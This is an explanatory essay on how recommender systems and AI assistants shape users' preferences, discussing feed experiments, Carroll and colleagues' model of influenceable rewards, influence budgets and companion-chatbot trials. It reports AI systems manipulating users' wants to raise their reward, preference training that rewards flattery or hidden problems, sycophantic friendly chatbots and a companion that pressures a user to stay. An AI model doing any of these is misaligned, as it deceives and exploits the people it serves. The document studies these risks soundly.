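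In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest why the Meta experiments found so little. In the summer of 2023 they paid nearly 5,000 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off made no detectable difference to their views, even though this group was about three times as large, which should have made an effect easier to detect.

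The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the algorithm presumably already followed such accounts, and they kept following them when the researchers turned the algorithm off.

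Elster's test of restoring the old situation is hard to apply to recommender systems. Turning off the algorithm appears to restore it, but the user still follows the accounts that the algorithm led her to. If her views stay the same, the algorithm may still have affected them. The same is true of Facebook users who had a ranked feed for years before anyone took it away.

The X experiment covered only one platform during one summer, and neither switch affected party loyalty or dislike of the other side. The people whose views changed were among the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

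These experiments mostly measured political opinions rather than preferences. Of the outcomes Gauthier and colleagues measured, the closest to a preference was whom people chose to follow, which did change. None of the experiments shows whether watching cookery videos for three months would give anyone a taste for cookery.

### Can satisfied preferences justify the system that shaped them?

Researchers usually describe a recommender as a system that estimates what people prefer and gives them more of it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this is an argument about welfare. It assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, and that their choices on a platform reveal the preferences that matter for their welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are connected. They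 think it relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined, so they doubt that recommenders have real information about what would make users better off.

The feedback loop strengthens the objection. If a good recommender is one that satisfies its users' preferences, the cookery feed got better as the woman's click rate rose to 70%. But by that standard, the system would have done just as well if it had happened to show her three months of history content and she had come to love that. In the simulation, the long-term system scored 7.49 by the tastes it had produced and −0.08 by the original ones, and either score is consistent with the instruction to satisfy preferences. Sunstein objected to the same circularity in lawmaking.

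Preference satisfaction still has some use as a standard. The circularity does no harm if someone would choose the same video by her old tastes and by her new ones. Khosrowi and Beck propose a research programme to ground recommenders better in theories of welfare.

Brown is more concerned with the gap between what people want and what they want to want. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Suppose someone skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy videos like it, or it may have caught his eye though he would rather see something else. He may be watching because he hates it, or his wife may have started talking to him. The system records twelve seconds of attention in each case and is likely to offer him more of the same. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate people's second-order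 desires by design.

The best evidence he cites for a conflict of this kind is an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Most participants (78%) set binding limits and kept using them into the last weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did. The fall was modest, though, so they may have been content with most of their use.

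Brown goes too far when he says that second-order desires can't be inferred from behaviour. Likes and reposts on X matched people's stated values fairly well, and many platforms already use surveys alongside engagement data. A second-order desire also isn't always a better guide than a first-order one, as Friedman's housewife shows. Someone's only reason for wishing he didn't enjoy soap operas may be that his friends sneer at them.

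Brown also thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting things with lesbian and bisexual themes. A system that gave her only what she asked for might never have suggested them. But users usually can't tell why they see what they see. In one of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman concludes from her feed that she must be behaving like a conservative one, when the system had based its suggestions on her neighbourhood. He therefore wants recommenders to ask people what they would like to see and to explain their suggestions, though he concedes that many users ignore the controls they already have.

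### Don't shops and newspapers do the same?

The best defence of recommenders is that everything people read, watch or buy shapes their tastes. An editor decides what goes on the front page, and the kings of Prussia eventually got their subjects to like potatoes. Brown himself begins by saying that recommendations from friends and guidebooks help to make us who we are. There is no neutral feed to go back to, since even a chronological one favours whoever posts most often.

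This is largely right as a defence of influence. If the woman learned that her feed had given her a taste for cookery, she could reasonably accept that and keep cooking, so the influence needn't be covert in Colburn's sense.

Unlike a supermarket, which has the same shelves for everyone and lets customers see what they are passing up, a feed changes for each person in response to what she did last and doesn't show her what it left out. Outsiders have trouble finding out too. TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, and Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, needed 323 experiments with fake accounts to show that accounts which started with Republican videos got a systematically different menu from those which started with Democratic ones. Fake accounts have no tastes, so the experiments couldn't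 show how the menus affected anyone. Online shops also personalise their pages, so the difference between feeds and shops is one of degree.

The defence that shops shape tastes too doesn't justify inferring what users want from what they click. If shops do shape tastes, then sales are also an uncertain guide to what customers would have wanted from a different shop. A grocer who stocks only potatoes can't tell from his sales whether his customers prefer them to bread, even if every other grocer does the same. To find out, he would have to stock bread, preferably before his customers got used to doing without it.

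## Bob and the conspiracy videos: whose preferences count when the AI can change them

Carroll's simulated recommender performed well when judged by the tastes it had given its users and badly when judged by the tastes they started with. More simulations would not settle which tastes should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) took up that question with a much smaller example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

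Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. He doesn't want the videos, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then does nothing, he goes back to how he was before. Like von Weizsäcker's labourer, he prefers what suits his current state.

| Score for one step | System does nothing | System shows videos |
|---|---|---|
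| Judged by Bob's natural preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Judged by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to the whole of Bob's life. A system that follows his natural preferences should keep the videos from him even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while one that follows a conspiracy theorist's preferences should show him the videos even if he has lost interest.

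Suppose the system runs for three steps and adds up how Bob feels about each step at the time. If it shows him videos throughout, he hates the first batch and loves the next two, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it does nothing, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so a system that maximises this total will convert him. Over two steps it would do nothing, because that would score 20 and converting him would score 0.

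### A model in which wants can change

The usual model for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and a reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add Θ, the set of states of mind a person could be in, and give each state of mind its own reward function. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

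⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation s and state of mind θ will leave her in situation s′ and state of mind θ′. An action can therefore change what she wants as well as what she gets. Bob's case has one situation, two actions and two states of mind.

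A state of mind here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing methods of preference learning can't reliably separate the three. For example, someone who rates a meal badly may dislike the food or may have just eaten.

The model describes Bob's predicament but doesn't resolve it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him the videos is best by one of his reward functions, while always showing them is best by the other. The designer must therefore choose an objective, a rule for scoring a whole history of actions and states of mind.

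The objective that converts Bob scores each step by how he feels at the time. It is also the natural choice if we try to simplify the problem by treating his state of mind as part of his situation and using a single reward function that depends on it.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system with one that always does nothing. The inaction baseline is the course a person's preferences would take with the inactive system. A system influences her if it changes the probabilities, relative to this baseline, of her being in different states of mind over time. On this definition, influence needn't be deliberate or bad.

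### Eight ways to count Bob's preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to three steps that begin with Bob in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences used to score a step | Do nothing | Show videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 | Converts him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Converts him |
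| Initial | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural-shift | Those he would have had at that step without the system | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | 30 | Ruled out | Nothing |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking only one step ahead | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged | Whichever the designer picks | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the pick |
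| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Nothing |

Most of these objectives protect Bob, but each has trouble elsewhere.

The claim that the system did Bob a favour, because he is happier as a conspiracy theorist, supports the real-time objective only if the scores he gives in the two states are on the same scale and we can add them up. Even then, the objective can lead the system to do something a person opposes in both states. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state of mind, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. She prefers inaction in both, but her scores are higher in the second state, so over three steps the system influences her twice and then stops, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 instead of the 15 it would get by doing nothing.

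The **final** objective is even more permissive. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because he would score the videos at 100 after watching them but would score inaction at only 10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues think that training a language model on people's comparisons can resemble this, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides a problem may win approval it wouldn't otherwise get. The resemblance depends on treating each word of the answer as a step. If the whole answer is one step, the training looks more like the myopic objective.

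Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he started out disliking the videos. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept showing them to him, and if he had recovered by chance, it would have converted him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later wouldn't necessarily help, since he would keep saying he wanted the videos. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a therapy chatbot could do something similar if its developers learned a patient's preferences once and then trained it to satisfy them over long conversations. The chatbot would encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient valued at the start, even if he was about to question them.

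An assistant with this objective can also change the preferences it was supposed to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because it still judges his life by his old ambition.

The **natural-shift** objective allows for changes that would have happened anyway. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, he would recover when left alone, so the objective would score the first step by his old preferences and the rest by his recovered ones. The system would show him one last batch of videos and then stop. This is better than locking him in, but the objective doesn't reward helping someone change in ways he wouldn't have managed alone. It also makes the same mistake with Derek, who would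 have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

Adding a constraint against any influence on preferences solves Derek's problem, but in most of the paper's examples it rules out every plan except doing nothing. A tutor would find it hard to teach if she had to leave every pupil's interests exactly as they would have been without her.

A **myopic** system looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't plan to change Bob in order to score higher later, but it would keep giving conspiracy videos to a conspiracy theorist. It can also influence people without planning to. Clickbait scores high now but later makes users disillusioned with their recommendations, so a myopic system will serve it every time to users who still trust its recommendations.

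With a **privileged** reward function, the designer decides which of Bob's preferences count. This gives good results if the designer chooses well. One well-known proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put Bob in that state and ask him.

Carroll and colleagues proposed **ParetoUD** as a way to permit some influence without choosing among a person's preferences. A plan π passes its first test only if

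EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences of state θ. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan beats by some of the person's preferences without losing by others. One batch of videos would cost Bob 110 points by his natural preferences, compared with inaction, so those preferences veto it.

The rule does sometimes recommend action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but in every state of mind they would prefer either career to staying stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice. The rule allows this because all of Taylor's possible preferences rank the status quo last, whereas Bob's possible preferences rank it differently from one another.

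Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be very useful. They don't think this makes assistance hopeless, since people often help friends through big changes without a theory of which version of the friend counts. That is true, but friends can usually see much that Bob's table leaves out.

### Why looking further ahead makes influence pay

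Bob's conversion doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the example. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two possible states of mind, a finite number of situations and no randomness, where a particular action permanently changes the person's mind. Let r₀ be the best long-run average score per step the system can get without changing the person's mind, and r₁ an average it can get after changing it, each judged by the person's preferences at the time. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then over a long enough period every plan that maximises real-time reward will change the person's mind.

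The main idea of the proof is that changing her mind takes a fixed number of steps and loses the system a fixed number of points. After that, the system gains r₁ − r₀ per step on average for as long as it runs, so its total gain eventually exceeds that loss, however large.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. If he hated the first batch a hundred times as much, scoring it −10,000, the system would still convert him as long as it planned at least 113 steps ahead.

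With his natural preferences, Bob strongly objects to what the first batch would do to him. But if we let him score it even lower to block the conversion, we also have to let him exaggerate his scores as a conspiracy theorist to secure it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

A designer also can't avoid the problem just by shortening the period the system plans for. That removes influence that takes a long time to benefit the system, but it makes clickbait more attractive, because the later loss of trust no longer counts. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time but ranks videos by how long people stay on the site after watching them. If engineers keep retraining it on its own results, and its predictions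 become accurate enough, it will act like a system that plans the whole session.

The theorem also covers good influence. A language teacher might be paid according to her pupils' ratings and find that those who come to love French rate her much higher than those who don't. She would then have a strong incentive to make them love it, and few parents would object.

### The same numbers at the brick kiln

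Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

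Many people would condemn the system for converting Bob but think Diana's trainer should nudge her, though Carroll and colleagues allow that nudging her might be paternalistic. Any objective that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective "may sometimes be unidentifiable from its formal structure alone".

Diana can get off the couch by herself, but the problem is more serious when the starting preference is deprived contentment. Suppose a woman at Jayamma's brick kiln has a phone assistant that can tell her about a nearby workshop where women are paid as much as men. She has accepted her wages, and messages about the workshop only remind her of them, so she scores a message at −100 and silence at 10. Once she has taken an interest in the workshop, she wants to hear about it, and she scores a message at 100 and silence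 at −100. If the messages stop, she loses interest, because everyone around her takes the low pay for granted.

This case uses Bob's numbers, so every row of the table stays the same. The rules that kept Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist also keep her from hearing about a better job. An assistant that goes by her initial preferences will never mention the workshop. The natural-shift objective gives the same result, because without the assistant she would have stayed resigned to her pay. The constrained objective forbids the messages because they would change her mind, and the myopic one counts only her dislike of the first message. Under ParetoUD, her resigned preferences are enough to rule the messages out.

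The inaction baseline leaves out only the assistant, so it is less neutral than it sounds. It still includes the kiln's owner, the neighbours and everything else that led her to expect little. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts telling her about the workshop as influence by the system, but none of these other influences. A rule that minimises departures from the baseline will therefore preserve whatever they produced. Such a rule was good for Bob because his baseline was a life without conspiracy theories.

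An AI following the real-time or final objective would tell her about the workshop, but only because she would give higher scores afterwards. It would just as readily send messages that taught her to take pride in accepting less, if she came to enjoy those as much. If the workshop turned out to be full and she scored each later message at −20, the messages would total −100 − 20 − 20 = −140 over three steps, and an AI following the real-time objective would send nothing. This resembles Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, in which people who learn what they might have can end up less satisfied.

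The kiln story and Bob's have the same numbers only because the model leaves out what the woman earns and what Bob loses by believing falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what a model omits. But even if the scores included her wages, an objective based on her own scores would still use whatever weight she gives them, and a resigned woman may give them very little. To count them for more, the designer would need reasons like Sen's or Nussbaum's for caring about what she can do and be.

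It would also help to separate beliefs from preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, scoring every step as the person would score it if her beliefs were correct. This would count against the videos, assuming they mislead Bob. It would favour telling the woman about the workshop if she dislikes the messages only because she wrongly thinks no such job exists or it isn't open to her. It would make no difference if her beliefs about the job were already correct.

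The veto is also less of an obstacle if the assistant can improve her options without first changing her mind. Baber would expect the woman to take equal pay if someone offered it. If so, she ranks equal pay above her present wage both before and after she takes an interest in the workshop, and under ParetoUD the assistant could help her get it. The assistant could help Sen's resigned woman get a good diet on the same grounds, because she always ranked it above a poor one. Requiring agreement therefore works reasonably well for people who have become content without changing their ranking, but it fails when the ranking has adapted, or when the only way to offer an option is to start a conversation the person doesn't want.

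### A limit on how far and how fast

If an AI that talks to people every day is bound to influence them, designers could try to limit that influence instead of forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes such a limit as one of several constraints on a system that tries to improve people's well-being. The paper criticises ParetoUD because in practice it would probably recommend inaction most of the time.

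Their limit compares a person's preferences under the AI's policy with her preferences under a baseline policy. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at step t, using the average over the different ways things could turn out. The AI must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for the total influence, and δ is supposed to limit how quickly preferences move.

Suppose we measure Bob's interest in conspiracy theories on a scale from 0 to 1, with one step a week. Without the system he would stay at 0. Let the budget B be 5 and δ be 0.3. The system can't turn him into a full conspiracy theorist, because that would put him at 1, which is more than δ away from 0. It could move him to 0.1 and keep him there for 50 weeks before the budget ran out.

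This has an advantage over the constrained objective, which forbids all influence. The assistant at the kiln could mention the workshop now and then, and the woman could decide whether to ask for more. If its designers were wrong about what was good for her, they would do less damage than if they had set out to change her mind. Anyone who isn't sure whether a person is like Bob or like Diana has a good reason to go slowly.

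Kanwal and Tran want to limit how fast Bob changes, but in their formulas δ limits only how far he can be from the baseline at any time. The system could therefore move him all the way to 0.3 in the first week. To limit the speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the distance can grow from one week to the next.

A change also counts against the budget again every week that it lasts. If an AI taught a woman to read and she wanted books for the rest of her life, that change would use up a little more of the budget each week, while a short-lived obsession might use less in total. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If a system was equally likely to move a user to the far left or the far right, the average could stay the same and the formula would register no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect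 this influence because it compares the probabilities of the different outcomes.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these details. If the baseline is inaction, telling the woman about the workshop uses up the budget and saying nothing uses none of it. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If we compared the assistant with a well-informed friend who would have told her about the workshop, silence would leave her far from the baseline and use up the budget instead. The same limit could therefore discourage the assistant from disturbing her resignation or from leaving it alone, depending on what the designer thinks she should have had.

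Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve their agency. They don't say how a system would recognise these cases. They also leave the distance measure, the size of the budget and the baseline for others to choose, and they haven't tested their proposal on anyone.

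Some of their other constraints could help. One requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. That would count against Bob's videos and allow true information about the workshop, although it wouldn't require the assistant to volunteer it. Another requires that the person not regret how things went when she looks back at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would have no regrets, so this constraint needs to be paired with the first. A third limits conflict between someone's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. It could count against telling the woman at the kiln about a fair wage, since that might set her sense of justice against her wish for a quiet life.

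A limit for each user may also not account for effects on a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how closely AI systems should follow the values of a population when circumstances are changing and people differ and affect one another. A nudge too small to matter to Bob could matter a good deal if millions of people received it and then talked to each other.

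### Moral choices over two weeks

People's preferences may change even without an AI influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the researchers repeated six of them twice in every session, shuffling the order so that people wouldn't recognise them. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

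When people made the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

These figures alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed. With βΔr = 2, as for the home worker, the Boltzmann formula implies that a person with fixed preferences departs from her usual answer about 12% of the time, which is well within the range Keswani and colleagues found.

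The better evidence comes from how people weighed the eight facts. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the same person's models agreed about new pairs of patients. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which random mistakes alone wouldn't explain. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was weak overall (−0.12), but some people changed much more than others. In the least stable group, which had 153 people, models trained on one session generally predicted answers less accurately the later those answers were given. Neural networks trained on one person's answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

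So some people's moral preferences, or at least how they applied them, probably shifted within two weeks. No AI was trying to persuade them, and their options hadn't changed, so these weren't adaptive preferences. But the study itself may have had some effect. Participants made sixty decisions about who gets a kidney, which is a lot of practice at something most people never do, and Kanwal and Tran cite a long line of research in which asking people for their preferences helps to form them.

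Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's preferences and ignore the rest, but their data often can't show which changes are legitimate. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, in which case an AI that followed those answers would let fatigue affect who gets a kidney. The researchers conclude that an AI needs to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. They did ask participants who completed all five sessions to describe how they had decided, but only at the end, which was too late to show when or why someone's approach had changed.

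This is a problem for an influence budget too. If a user's answers about her moral views change during two weeks with an assistant, its designers can't tell how much they would have changed without it. A randomised experiment, like the one with X's feeds, could estimate the assistant's average effect. At the kiln, such an experiment could show what the assistant had changed, but not how working there had changed the women's expectations, because both groups would have worked there.

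## Companion chatbots: a trial of what repeated use does to wants

A randomised experiment can show how much an AI has changed its users on average. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two such trials on AI companionship with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They tested whether people who talk to a friendly chatbot every day come to want it more, and whether they also come to enjoy it more.

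Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but some gamblers and drug users keep wanting something they like less and less.

### Five degrees of friendliness

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They varied the strength with a multiplier λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In tests, a user could undo written instructions, a simpler method, just by asking the model for a different manner, but such requests hardly affected the steered model.

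In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and were asked to complete a survey about a month later.

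The table compares the friendly versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the main trial. The first five rows are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
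| Mood just after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The 5.83 is the gap between the two groups at the end of the month, adjusted for what each person had said at the start, not a rise over the month. Both groups used a chatbot, so the gap doesn't measure how a friendly chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have had none. Among people who had only one session, the gap a month later was 1.29 points, which could easily be due to chance.

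### Enjoyment faded and sadness at stopping grew

In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging.

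Every Friday, participants also said how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.04 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier chatbots. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

Liking and wanting did diverge, but not by much. Engagement ratings for the friendly versions fell only about 3 points out of 100 over the month. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad that something is over isn't quite the same as a drive to continue it. Sadness also rose among people with the cold versions, who enjoyed their chatbot more as time went on.

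Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends and found that 23% of participants were getting sadder about stopping while liking the chatbot less, which they call a signal of dependency. But 68% were getting sadder and 41% were liking it less, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown both. For most people, wanting and liking still moved together. The friendly versions did make the dependency signal more common, by about one extra person in 23. The increase was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed their feelings with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

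At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session (interval 1.74 to 2.33). Their choices are a useful but weak check on the survey answers, because the friendly and cold versions didn't differ significantly, people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, and some people say goodbye out of politeness.

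Enjoyment, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claimed a life of its own put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28, not far below the peak. Friendlier versions were also much more sycophantic in tests, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the appeal was warmth and how much was agreement.

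Using the friendly versions for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People noticed when the chatbot remembered past conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). They did about as well as people who had only one session, so the conversations may have wasted their time rather than harmed them.

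### What a learner would conclude from heavier use

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to talk to a companion chatbot or ring a friend. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, except that the chatbot may have a pull on her beyond her enjoyment of it. The numbers are invented.

| What has happened | Enjoyment of the chatbot | Enjoyment of ringing a friend | Extra pull of the chatbot | Chance she picks the chatbot |
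|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| The chatbot has improved | 3 | 2 | 0 | 73% |
| Her friend has become hard to reach | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| She wants the chatbot more but enjoys it less | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 73% |

A learner given only data on how often she opens the app will infer in each of the last three rows that the chatbot is now better for her than ringing her friend. That is true in the second row. It is also true in the third, but only because ringing her friend has got worse, and her evenings are less enjoyable than they used to be. In the last row it is false if enjoyment is what matters. Requests for longer conversations or more messages would mislead the learner in the same way, because they too are evidence of wanting.

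Asking her how much she enjoyed each conversation would help the learner separate these cases, as long as it keeps asking. In the trial, friendliness appealed to people much more at first than it did later, which is a problem for developers who train models on approval of single conversations. The friendly chatbots were also more enjoyable but left people no healthier, so enjoyment isn't the same as benefit.

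Wanting something without enjoying it isn't always a mistake. Someone who visits a difficult uncle in hospital every week may not enjoy it but would say it was worth doing. So before discounting the woman's use of the chatbot, a learner should also find out whether she approves of it.

### Closer to addiction than to sour grapes

Participants in the main trial could talk to their chatbot every weekday. Signs of wanting it grew, while enjoyment of the friendly versions faded. This change left participants more open to frustration, unlike Aesop's fox, who spared himself frustration by giving up a want he couldn't satisfy.

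Kirk and colleagues point out that the comparison with addiction has limits. The strongest dose put people off, and the trial found no clear harm to health. They think a better model may be displacement, in which heavy use crowds out something healthier. They didn't follow people after the chatbot was gone, so we don't know whether the wanting faded in a week or lasted for months.

Habit can explain some of the results without a new want. In the economists' formula, satisfaction is c − 0.5h, where c is what a person has now and h is what she is used to. Someone who gets 6 units of conversation a day has a satisfaction of 6 at first and 3 once she is used to it. If the conversations then stop, she drops to −3, whereas she was at 0 without them before she formed the habit. She enjoys the conversations less and stopping feels worse, but she prefers having them to not having them by exactly 6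 throughout. The formula can't explain why people with the friendly versions became keener on AI companionship in future.

### When human company becomes harder to get

People who turn to a chatbot because they have fewer people to talk to are choosing under a constraint. The woman whose friend is hard to reach may still prefer her friend, in which case her preference is blocked. If she gradually loses interest in ringing anyone, her preference has adapted. The chatbot could also have caused the constraint, for instance if her friend stopped ringing because the woman was always busy with the chatbot.

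*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them were surveyed again. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later, even after allowing for whether companionship had initially been their main reason for using it. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

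These links are small. For a user one standard deviation above average in intensity at the second survey, reduced contact with people was linked to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured that contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced it or whether people turned to the chatbot because they already had less of it. They also lost 63% of the original sample, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. Intensive users and happier people were less likely to come back, and a statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this.

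Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries and found some evidence that each predicts the other. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection went on to use social chatbots more, but heavier use didn't significantly predict lower scores. Heavier use did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation.

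A companion can also make itself harder to leave. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said that after she wished her AI companion good morning and told him she loved him, he asked over and over whether she meant it. Users like her felt responsible for their companions' feelings. If she stays to avoid hurting him, that worry deters her from leaving, much as fear of their managers deterred the employees from speaking. In her case, though, the software created the deterrent.

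### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they were assigned.

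The researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so that last finding may mean that lonely people talked to it more, rather than that the chatbot made people lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one at all was good or bad for people. Averages may also hide a small group with serious problems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

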